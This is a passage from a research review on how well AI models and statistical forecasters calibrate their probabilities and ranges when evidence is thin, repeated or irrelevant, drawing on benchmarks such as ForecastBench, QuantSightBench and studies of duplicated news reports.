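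In a more recent comparison using ForecastBench, Dominus grouped 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. The average entrant did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%, and worst where it was close to 0 or 100%. The difference was 0.035 in Brier score across all entrants and 0.013 among the 90 strongest. Halawi and colleagues found a similar pattern with much older models, and hedging may again be part of the reason. However, a price near 50% is a poor sign of thin evidence, since a close election with plenty of polls can produce one too. About half the market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%, so the overall score depends heavily on questions that appear almost settled.

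### Forecasting AI progress

Past cases are an unreliable guide to AI progress because the systems involved are soon out of date. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment. Five months later, several systems had statistically tied that score. The survey asked about a win, not a tie, but the tie came early enough to suggest that all three groups had expected slower progress.

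One Metaculus question concerned how well AI bots would place in one of the platform's Quarterly Cup tournaments. The professional forecasters had found the current standings, in which the two bots they were watching ranked 277th and 299th, and they gave the event a 0.7% chance. The bots forecasting the question had not found the standings. One wrote that it was "unable to find specific historical rankings" and then cited a general trend of AI models being competitive. The bots forecast 81%, and the event happened.

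The bot that mentioned the missing rankings had at least noted that its evidence was thin. That makes 81% surprisingly high, since the most relevant fact was missing and would have pointed strongly the other way. The bots turned out to be right, but this is weak evidence that their confidence was justified, because the outcome was only 1.6 times as likely under a forecast of 81% as under one of 50%.

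The professionals' miss is more informative because they were so sure. Suppose an observer had thought there was a 10% chance that professionals are so overconfident about AI progress that events they rate at 0.7% happen 10% of the time. The miss is 14 times as likely if that is true as if their forecasts are calibrated, so it raises the observer's 10% to 61%. This calculation only works if nobody picked the question for its outcome. Even when forecasters are perfectly calibrated, about one in 143 of the events they rate at 0.7% will happen, so a platform with hundreds of questions will have such cases to show.

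One question like this can also distort a whole season's results. Under FutureEval's head-to-head formula, if bots forecast 81% and professionals forecast 0.7% for an event that happens, the bots gain 475 points. Averaged over the 99 questions that both groups forecast in spring 2026, that would be 4.8 points per question, nearly four times the professionals' lead that season.

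## Numerical forecasts and whether the ranges widen

A forecaster can show that it knows less by widening its range, for example from 450–550 hospital admissions to 200–1,200, while keeping its best guess at 500. A single probability has no width to adjust, so ranges test more directly whether confidence responds to thin evidence. So far, language models have given ranges that are too narrow, especially on questions where they searched repeatedly. Some models built for numerical series do better, even with short histories.

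### Scoring a range

Coverage alone is easy to game, because a range from zero to a trillion contains nearly every answer. The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, also charges for width. For a range from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true value falls outside the range).

Lower is better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so every unit of distance outside the range costs 20 points.

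Suppose one forecaster predicts 400 to 600 hospital admissions and another predicts 300 to 700. If the count is 550, the first scores 200 and the second 400. If it is 640, the first scores 200 + 20 × 40 = 1,000 and the second still scores 400. If these were the only possible outcomes, the wider range would be better whenever the chance of 640 was above 25%.

Forecasters get the best expected score by giving honest ranges. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 penalty point, but it removes 20 if the true value lies above that end. Raising it therefore improves the expected score until the chance that the true value lies higher falls to 5%, and the same reasoning applies to the lower end. When there is less evidence, more than 5% of the probability lies beyond each end of the old range, so widening the range improves the expected score.

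### Ranges on 1,000 news questions

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 language models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles. One question was how many million ounces short the silver supply would fall in 2025 (the answer was 117.6). The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models answered under three conditions: with the question alone, with a short background text, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles.

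No model reached 90% coverage, even with search. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4%, GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, GLM-4.7 with 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the shortfall, though it could explain the order of the leading models. If the errors were normally distributed, Gemini's ranges would have had to be about 31% wider to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's about 89% wider.

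Some of the questions were closer to look-ups than forecasts. One was about how much annual climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide by 2035, a figure governments had settled in November 2024. Such questions probably make coverage look better than it would be on real forecasts.

If a model widens its ranges by the right amount when it has less information, its coverage should stay the same. Qin and Andriushchenko report that coverage generally rose when models received background and rose again when they could search. Search raised coverage most for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. Their coverage was lower when they had less information, so their ranges did not widen enough.

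Some of the stronger models differ in that their coverage was only slightly lower with search. GPT-5.1 covered 76% to 78% with background alone, depending on how much reasoning it did, and 74.6% with search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 70% to 73% with background alone and 68.0% with search. These small declines could be chance. If coverage is about the same in both conditions, the widths changed in about the right proportion, but the ranges were too narrow throughout. That is a milder failure because a user could correct it by widening every range by the same factor.

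The results are less favorable when questions are grouped by number of searches. Models decided when to stop searching. Pooled across all models, coverage fell steadily from about 86% on questions that took one round to about 65% on those that took five. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute the decline to difficulty, since harder questions call for more searching. That is likely, but a calibrated forecaster would reach 90% coverage on hard questions too. Under the same normal assumption, the ranges would have had to be about 11% wider after one round and 76% wider after five to reach that level. Repeated searching was a sign that information was hard to find, and the final ranges did not widen enough to reflect it. If models with poor coverage also search more, that may explain part of the decline.

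The widths also depended on how long the model reasoned and how the prompt was worded, not just on the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage with background alone rose from 65% to 73% when it reasoned for longer about the same text. Naming a 90% target in the search prompt raised coverage from 68.2% to 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 67.0% to 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower coverage without a target was not an error in itself, because a range with no stated probability can't be overconfident.

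The search prompt also told models to "rely on prior knowledge with wide intervals" if they found no relevant article. A model that gave a wide range after an empty search may just have been following this instruction. The benchmark therefore can't show whether models would widen their ranges unprompted when it matters most.

### Do ranges widen where errors are larger?

Qin and Andriushchenko argue that the models adjust to difficulty. They plot the width of the ranges against the size of the errors and find a positive relationship for every model. But they divide both quantities by the true value, which can create a positive relationship by itself.

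A forecaster that always answers "50 to 150", whatever the question, can still show a correlation between relative width and relative error. If the true values on five questions are 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150, its relative widths are 2, 1.33, 1, 0.8 and 0.67. Its relative errors, measured from the midpoint of 100, are 1, 0.33, 0, 0.2 and 0.33. The correlation is 0.83, although the range never changes, because both measures are divided by the true value and a small true value inflates both.

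Measuring errors from the midpoint of the range creates a second link between width and error, because a wide, lopsided range produces a large error even when the median is right. If a model gives a median of 100 and a range from 10 to 1,000, the midpoint is 505. If the true value is 100, the plot shows an error of 405%, although the median is exactly right. The prompt also asked for a median, and measuring errors from that would have avoided this problem.

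The models may still widen their ranges on harder questions, but the plot is poor evidence that they do. A better check would sort the questions by the width of the range relative to the model's own median and compare coverage for narrow and wide ranges.

A related problem affects the benchmark's results by answer size. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Because the questions are grouped by their true answers, the top group includes surprisingly high outcomes, which are the most likely to exceed a range. Even a calibrated forecaster would show some decline in that group, though probably a much smaller one.

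### Growth that may not last

In QuantSightBench, newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models gave worse forecasts on series that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly reverse. They tested up to 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model gave five percentiles for every forecast, from the 10th to the 90th.

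The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It works like a Brier score added up over every possible threshold, so a forecast scores worse the further it places probability from the outcome. They then ranked the models by an index of general capability and checked whether higher-ranked models forecast better. In the table, a positive correlation means that they did.

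| Series | How far ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities in a simulated strategy game | Shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Quantities in a simulated strategy game | Longest horizon | −0.42 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | 210 days | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth, then a crash | 210 days | +0.61 |
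| US house prices after 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices in hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

The two simulated series help isolate the cause, because both include a sudden fall but more capable models forecast worse only when the growth before it was accelerating. An appendix describes the straight-line series as showing no correlation, which conflicts with the +0.61 in the main text, but in neither case did more capable models do worse. Influenza, which rises less steeply, showed no significant relationship with capability.

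The measles forecasts started from 12 weeks of rising case counts, with no label identifying what the numbers were. Such a record can establish a growth rate, but it contains almost no information about when the growth will end. A good forecaster would take into account that explosive growth usually stops, and would assign substantial probability to low outcomes.

The more capable models widened their ranges. The correlation between capability and the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile was +0.73 in the strategy game and +0.45 for measles. But the extra width came from raising the upper end, and the share of outcomes below the 10th percentile hardly changed with capability. When the growth trend broke, the upper end was far above the outcome, which worsened the score.

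Wider ranges also improved coverage at the upper end, so the two measures give conflicting results. Averaged across the models, only 61% of outcomes in the game and 21% of those in the 16-week measles forecasts fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90% on both.

The 21% also complicates Merrill and colleagues' explanation that high upper ends hurt the models' scores on routine measles seasons, because the upper end was too low in the other 79% of cases. The CRPS combines penalties on each percentile, and the penalty for the 90th is nine times as large per unit when the outcome is above the forecast as when it is below. Overshoots could therefore decide the ranking only if they were enormous, and some were. Five models had average scores above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks. The result seems to depend heavily on a minority of extremely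 high forecasts. These are a serious fault if a hospital plans around one, but they are weaker evidence about the typical forecast.

In one forecast of Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly noted that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty", but its medians still followed the trend and were about seven million times the eventual value. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models directly about such episodes, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Yet naming the country and the type of data did not improve the hyperinflation results. For COVID-19 cases, naming the country and start date turned a negative correlation into a positive one. A general warning that the trend might not continue was less useful. It left the correlation clearly negative for COVID-19 and hyperinflation, and weakened it for house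 prices.

Scoring forecasts on yes-or-no questions does not detect this failure. Suppose cases end at 100, and two forecasters both give a 30% chance of more than 500. They get the same Brier score on that question, even if one forecaster's range extends to 1,000 and the other's to a billion. Merrill and colleagues converted the models' game forecasts into answers to such questions and found that more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.50, compared with −0.51 under the CRPS. ForecastBench and KalshiBench use yes-or-no scoring, so neither would reveal the problem.

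The 95% intervals for the long-range game and measles correlations almost reach zero, and removing three Mistral models halves the measles correlation to −0.20. The researchers chose the house-price, hyperinflation and COVID-19 series because they knew the growth trend had broken, so we can't tell from those series how often the failure would occur in ordinary use. The measles data are better for this because they include every usable season from 35 years.

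### A model that widens by construction

Some statistical models have the right response built in. A Gaussian process treats the values of an unknown curve as jointly normal, with a correlation that fades as points get farther apart. In a common version, two points at distance d have a correlation of

r = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Suppose the curve has a long-run mean m and standard deviation σ, and the forecaster has one exact observation y. The forecast at distance d is m + r(y − m), and its variance is σ²(1 − r²).

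| Distance from the observation | Weight on the observation | 90% range around the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | ±0 |
| ℓ/2 | 88% | ±0.77σ |
| ℓ | 61% | ±1.31σ |
| 2ℓ | 14% | ±1.63σ |
| Very far | 0% | ±1.64σ |

Far from its data, the model's forecast returns to the long-run mean and its range widens to the full spread of the curve, which is the numerical equivalent of falling back on a base rate. Given a few weeks of rising cases, this version would forecast that they eventually return to their usual level, whereas the language models forecast continued growth.

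How reliable the widening is depends on the assumptions behind it. If a forecaster sets ℓ at twice its real value, the 90% range at a distance of one real ℓ shrinks to ±0.77σ and contains the true value only about 64% of the time. With a short record, the forecaster has to estimate ℓ and σ from the same few observations or borrow them from similar series. The width of a Gaussian process's range also depends only on those settings and on where the observations lie, so it doesn't change when the future stops resembling the past.

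### Time-series models with short histories

Time-series foundation models are neural networks that train on huge collections of numerical series and then forecast new ones without further training. No formula forces their forecast ranges to widen, so they have to learn when to widen them.

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. They generated 7,200 artificial series from nine kinds of process, so the series could not have been in the model's training data. The model received 24, 48, 96 or 200 past values and forecast the next 12. Because it produces only the 10th to 90th percentiles, its widest available range was one meant to contain 80% of outcomes.

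TimesFM-3's average coverage was between 80% and 83% at all four lengths. The classical statistical methods had much the same trouble with short records as the forecaster with four past values. They covered too little with 24 values and reached 80% or more only with at least 96. TimesFM-3 seems to have learned roughly how much less information a short record contains. However, its training included artificial series, and some may have resembled the test processes.

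Coverage was good on average but ranged from 58% to 92% across the 36 combinations of process and length. It averaged only 70% on series that drift without returning to a fixed level. On series whose level had suddenly jumped, TimesFM-3's ranges covered 83% to 89%. Every classical method covered at least 97% on those series, but with ranges about twice as wide. The classical ranges had widened too much, and TimesFM-3 had the better interval score.

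Averaging over time can also hide errors. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that calibration error pooled over all forecast steps never exceeds the average of the errors at each step. The pooled error can be far smaller, because too much coverage at one step cancels out too little at another. The same study adjusted models' ranges using the earliest fifth of their forecasts, and calibration improved in 62% of the cases it tested. Such corrections need a record of earlier forecasts, as does conformal prediction, which sets the width of a range from past errors. A new series has hardly any earlier forecasts to use.

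On real data the results depend on the model. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, gave six models varying amounts of history about electricity use in Poland and asked for 80% ranges for the next 24 hours. Chronos-2's coverage was off by 17 percentage points with 120 hours of history and by only 4 with 624. The measure ignores direction, so the 17-point error could mean coverage of 63%, which would be overconfident, or 97%, which would not. TiRex stayed within 4 points at every length. Sundial was overconfident at every length, with only about 35% of the values falling inside its 80% ranges, so a short record was not its main problem.

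A forecaster also has less information when it predicts further ahead. With traffic counts taken every second, TimesFM (an earlier version than TimesFM-3) was almost perfectly calibrated 10 seconds ahead. When it forecast the next 30 minutes, its 80% ranges contained only 7% of the values, while Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 points of the target. This is a large difference, but the traffic record is so short that the test design allows only two separate 30-minute forecasts.

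Broader surveys and longer forecasts suggest the problem is moderate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that five foundation models were better calibrated than two baselines and showed no general tendency toward over- or underconfidence. When Ebrahim and colleagues extended their own test to 48 steps, TimesFM-3's coverage fell from 79% in the first 12 steps to 76% in the last 24. Its coverage was also about 76% on 1,000 real monthly series. When they shortened the histories of those series, TimesFM-3's average error was about 13% higher with 24 months of data than with the full record. That test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the ranges widened to match.

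### Storms missing from the training data

A weather model can have plenty of data about today's atmosphere but little experience of the event it needs to forecast. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) deliberately creates this situation. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is absent from the training data. According to the study's 2024 preprint, the researchers trained several versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, while others had it with Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed, either worldwide or from one ocean region. The researchers then had every version forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

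The versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the model could not forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data, according to the research group's website, envfluids. It could, to some extent, learn from strong storms in one region and forecast them in another. A user could not have told from ordinary accuracy scores which version was trained without the strongest storms. FourCastNet gives a single forecast without a range, so the experiment can't show whether a model might have indicated that it had too little information.

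Newer weather models give ranges by simulating many possible futures. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with a leading physics-based system on 178 cyclones, using about 50 simulations per forecast. Google DeepMind's FGN predicted storm positions better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds early in the forecast, and the spread of their simulations was still miscalibrated.

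The training data may explain part of this. Both models learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates the strongest winds. Even after further training on more realistic data, their storms still resembled those in ERA5. Simulations from models trained on such a record will tend to underestimate strong storms too, and running more of them won't reveal the error. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. The model predicted storm intensity better than specialized physics-based models, which suggests that the weak winds came at least partly from gaps in the data.

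## Experiments that change the evidence a model is shown

To find out whether a forecaster's confidence depends on its evidence, researchers can ask it the same question several times and change only what it reads. They can add news articles, remove them one at a time (sometimes while reading the model's internal activity), replace them with irrelevant numbers, or show several copies of one report. Forecasts also vary when the evidence stays the same. When Lu and Zhang ran one of their forecasters twice on the same inputs, its forecasts differed by an average of 6 percentage points. If forecasts move by more than that, the change in evidence caused the shift. Benchmark averages can't isolate the effect of evidence, because questions with little coverage may also be harder for other reasons.

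These experiments also have clear right answers. Relevant news should raise some forecasts and lower others, but a calibrated forecaster's average over many questions should hardly change, because it can't predict which way the news will move each forecast. Irrelevant text or a second copy of an article should not change its forecast. Many tested models fail because extra text makes them more likely to commit to an answer even when it adds no information. The strongest recent models do much better with repeated evidence, at least when they are told which reports share a source.

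### Adding news

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The questions dated from January to July 2025, with 25 in each of six categories. Each model answered once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question opened. The accuracy figures below are averages over the four models.

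| Category | Right without news | Right with news | GPT-5 Brier score without news | GPT-5 Brier score with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| All | 64% | 62% | 0.23 | 0.21 |

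Overall, the news made almost no difference to accuracy. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, gained 3 points, and the others lost between 2 and 4. The news seems to have helped on finance and sports and hurt on entertainment and technology, but all four models answered the same 25 questions in each category, so chance could produce swings of ten points or more.

The table leaves out the other models' Brier scores because some of them can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score on them was 0.40. The worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.34 for a forecaster that gives each of its answers at least a 50% chance. GPT-4.1 probably gave its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes", as four of the models in KalshiBench seem to have done.

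Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning and describe three recurring ways in which news changed a model's right answer to a wrong one. In one example, the question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13. A model raised its estimate from 34% to 54% after reading that the index was "flirting with 6000" and that strategists were targeting 6,100. In another, a model was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. It went from 85% confidence in "no" to 65% confidence in "yes" after reading headlines that described such a rise as likely, although no government had adopted the policy.

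In both cases the news was relevant, and it was reasonable to raise the forecast somewhat. A single outcome can't show that 54% was too high. The model failed more clearly in the third example, where the question was whether applications to MATS, an academic program, would open in March. Without news, the model identified the program and gave "yes" a 58% chance. When the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model misread the question as being about the trucking show and answered "no". The articles were irrelevant to the question, so the model should have kept its first forecast, as if the search had returned nothing.

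The prompt may have encouraged the models to misinterpret missing evidence. It included a sample answer, about a possible change in a company's leadership, with the words "The absence of recent news increases confidence". That inference is sound only after a search that would have found such news, but the models saw the sample even in the condition where nobody had searched.

### Revising a forecast after one article

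A forecaster should also adjust its forecast by the right amount when a new report arrives. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) describes EvolveCast, a test that compares changes in models' forecasts with changes in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts. For each comment on a Metaculus question, the researchers searched for news from the week before and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment, which gave them 1,613 pairs of questions and articles. Six small open-weight models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, forecast each question twice, first as of the day it opened and then as of the article's date with the article's headline in the prompt.

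According to the paper's abstract, models often moved their forecasts in the right direction but by too little. The detailed results on direction are less favorable. The researchers classified each change as up, down or no change, and the models' stated probabilities matched the crowd's direction in only 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing would match about a third of the time. When the researchers asked only which way the forecast should move, the best model matched the crowd in 49% of cases.

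The evidence that the models changed their forecasts too little is also indirect. The main measure is the squared gap between the model's change and the crowd's, and the results correspond to a typical gap of 15 or 16 percentage points. Changing a forecast too much or too little could produce a gap of that size, and there is no comparison with a model that never changes its forecast. When asked directly about the direction of change, the two larger reasoning models strongly favored "no change", which is better evidence that they moved too little.

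Two features of the scoring probably make the models look worse than they are. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so none of them could report a move from 60% to 63%. The researchers also describe converting the crowd's probability P for the correct outcome to

1 / (1 + e^(−log₂ 2P)),

which turns certainty into 73%. The models' figures, however, are probabilities of "yes". If the calculation follows this description, then on a question that resolves "no", a model that correctly lowers its forecast counts as moving the wrong way.

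These problems matter less when comparing the same model under two conditions. Yuan and colleagues gave models either the latest article alone or the whole sequence of articles. With the whole sequence, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's match rate fell from 34% to 30%, and from 49% to 44% on the direct question. The number of times the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" when the crowd had not moved rose from 221 to 278. Including the crowd's forecast in the prompt made no measurable difference. These models did not use additional evidence well, but they are far smaller than the best current systems.

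Lu and Zhang's small models had the opposite problem. Their average forecast rose from about 20% when the search found no articles to 46% when it found three to five, on questions where 15% of the events happened. The articles themselves were at least partly responsible, because turning the search on for the same 500 questions raised one model's average from 33% to 49%. Events with more coverage may also be more likely to happen, which could explain some of the rise.

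### Panels of numbers with no predictive value

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, by the independent researcher Pranav Aggarwal, tests what models do when the evidence looks relevant but cannot help. Aggarwal asked 12 models, acting as an analyst's assistant, whether a share would close higher ten trading days later, or whether a cryptocurrency would be worth more in 30 days. Such short-term price movements are close to coin flips. A model could give a probability, call a search tool that returned nothing about the future, or decline and tell the client that nobody could reliably predict the outcome.

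The main test used 40 cases, and the price ended higher in half of them. The full panel resembled a trader's screen, with moving averages, measures of momentum and volatility, trading volume, and a label for the state of the market.

| What the model saw | Share of responses that gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and one earlier price | 14.8% |
| The full panel | 54.0% |
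| The full panel for a different company | 3.5% |

The last row shows that the models checked whose data they had, unlike the model that read about the trucking show. In a smaller test with seven models, the share of responses that gave a forecast rose with the number of indicators, from 0% with none to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

Another experiment compared real and false data on 24 combinations of asset and date. Models gave a forecast 24.5% of the time with a short panel of real data (price, seven-day price change, a momentum indicator and trading volume), 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every number was wrong. (The paper sometimes calls the short panel "no panel".) Aggarwal concludes that the authoritative look of the data, not the information in it, makes models commit to a forecast.

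This comparison can't establish that. Aggarwal took the false numbers from another date for the same asset and adjusted them to be consistent with each other, so the models had no way to detect the substitution. A trader with a profitable rule would act on the false panels about as often as on real ones, so we should expect equal rates whether or not a model is using the information. The rise from the short panel to the full one is better evidence, because the extra indicators made models more willing to forecast without making their predictions any better.

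The models could read the panels. When Aggarwal asked questions that the data did answer, such as whether the momentum indicator was above 42.6, the models never declined and made one error in 859 answers. They could also recognize unpredictability when a prompt raised the issue. An instruction to judge first whether anyone could know the answer reduced the forecast rate on the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

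The average across the 12 models hides large differences between them. In the experiment with false numbers, three Claude models produced most of the effect. Together they gave a forecast 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% of the time with either full panel. Four models never gave a forecast, though one of these mostly produced output that the software couldn't read. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma gave a forecast at least 88% of the time with every panel.

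These differences changed when Aggarwal ran the models on a separate set of cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a forecast for 46% of the full panels in the first experiment and for none in the second, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 12.5% to 86%. A model's results on one set of questions are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

### How serious the extra forecasts are

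The 54.0% figure counts every response that gave a probability, including 50%. Counting only forecasts at least 15 points from 50% lowers it to 7.5%. With the full panel, the average forecast was 7.7 points from 50%, compared with 4.7 points for the question alone. If the outcome really is a coin flip, a forecast 7.7 points off has an expected Brier score of 0.256, against 0.250 for a forecast of 50%. Most of these responses were close to what a good forecaster would say. Still, a client might act on "57%" but would not act on "nobody can know".

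The actual forecasts scored 0.281. Events that the models rated at 55% to 65% happened only 35% of the time, while those they rated at 35% to 45% happened 67% of the time. The models may have followed recent trends that then happened to reverse. Because the models agreed with one another 90% of the time and the 257 forecasts concern at most 40 events, a few reversals would affect many forecasts at once. This explanation is more likely than Aggarwal's, which is that the models tend to favor the wrong outcome. If they did so reliably, anyone could predict prices by reversing their forecasts, and the questions would not be unpredictable.

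A more basic limitation is that the experiment doesn't test whether models notice that useful information is missing, because the uncertainty in these questions is aleatoric. No article would let a model know where a share price will be in two weeks. The weather questions are also flawed because their panels gave the chance of rain from a set of simulations, which have some skill even ten days ahead. A model that read 24% and forecast 24% was behaving sensibly, but its forecast was scored as a failure. Weather also produced the largest increase of the three additional subjects, from 9% to 56%.

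An experiment on medical reasoning comes closer to the case of missing information. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model was most confident when the evidence was strong and clear, less confident when it was moderate, and least confident when information was missing. The model was also more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when the evidence was equally strong. But its confidence did not respond properly when evidence conflicted, and it varied with the format of the prompt. These results show that a model's confidence can fall when information is missing, but that fall alone doesn't show that confidence matched accuracy at each level of evidence.

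### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal then trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unpredictable questions. The 540 training cases were artificial, and most were about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases came with an impressive but useless panel. Aggarwal paired these with cases in which a panel did settle the question, so that the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

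On the original 40 cases, the trained model never gave a forecast, whatever panel it saw, and it still answered all the answerable questions. The result held up on the separate cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions when the prompt left room for reasoning. (With no forecasts in 40 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.)

Aggarwal tested whether the model had simply learned to decline anything about the future. It declined none of the questions about future events that were easy to work out, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour. It declined every question about something that had already happened but was hidden, such as the result of a die under a cover.

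The skill depended heavily on the prompt. A rigid answer format that left no room for reasoning cut accuracy on answerable questions from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. In one run with a slightly smaller training set, the model gave a forecast on all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions. Its forecasts were an average of 18.5 percentage points from 50%, which is more extreme than those of the 12 larger models.

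A bigger problem for forecasting is that the training treats some partly predictable events as unpredictable. The questions in training and testing were either settled by the text or supposed to be pure chance, but most forecasting questions fall in between. The training set included 24 sports matches with "decline" as the correct response, and the test set treated other matches the same way. Yet the models in *LLM-SoccerArena* could identify some matches whose results were fairly predictable. A model that declines every match gives up valuable forecasts. It would presumably also decline to forecast the finance minister's departure, where the base rate is useful even without news.

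### One source, many reports

Repetition is a common reason that a search returns a lot of text but little evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The sample held only about 28% of the full collection and missed many copies, so the true share is higher.

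The same researchers tested whether copies make a model more likely to accept a claim. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and asked four models whether each was true. Because the people don't exist, the models had no evidence except the reports. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
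|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models usually rejected a claim when it was reported once but usually accepted it when the report was repeated, and a note that the copies shared a source made no significant difference. Both models accepted the claim less often with ten copies than with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so repetition could do little to raise its acceptance rate.

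When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between "true" and "false", its rise from 64% to 76% could be chance. The effect is clearer when the model could also answer "unsure". It then accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three reports in different words. When a note explained that the copies shared one source, it answered "unsure" every time. Three newspapers that choose to print a story provide slightly more evidence than one, because each has editors who could have rejected it, but hardly enough to justify such a jump. These are judgments about factual claims, but a forecaster that reads copied rumors about a minister faces much the same problem.

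In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words arguing for one answer, in the same order, as either one search result or four. Splitting the text raised the probability that four small models assigned to that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. An arbitrary choice about how to split articles can therefore change a forecast.

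Larger models can recognize that two reports share a source and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, showed GPT-5.5 a report of a clinical trial and then added either a later analysis of the same trial or a report of a separate one. In one set of cases, about the migraine-prevention drug erenumab, GPT-5.5 correctly identified which addition came from an independent trial in all ten attempts. But when the researchers asked it in separate conversations to combine the evidence, it marked the later analysis as independent support in all five attempts.

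GPT-5.5 made the same mistake with two other treatments. On two further sets of cases, telling the model to group the reports by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the truly independent trial. Few treatments were tested, and repeating a question shows only that the model's answer is stable. But the pattern resembles Aggarwal's finding that models judged a question unpredictable when asked whether it could be predicted, but otherwise often gave a forecast. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested models on 500 scenarios with disagreeing sources and likewise found that identifying a fact about a source and using it in a judgment are separate abilities.

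Measuring the error requires a problem with a known right answer. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and each report about it is correct 65% of the time. One report that it happened gives a probability of 65%. Three independent ones give odds of (0.65/0.35)³, about 6.4 to 1, or a probability of 86%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the probability should stay at 65%. If they share a source but add errors of their own, it should fall between 65% and 86%.

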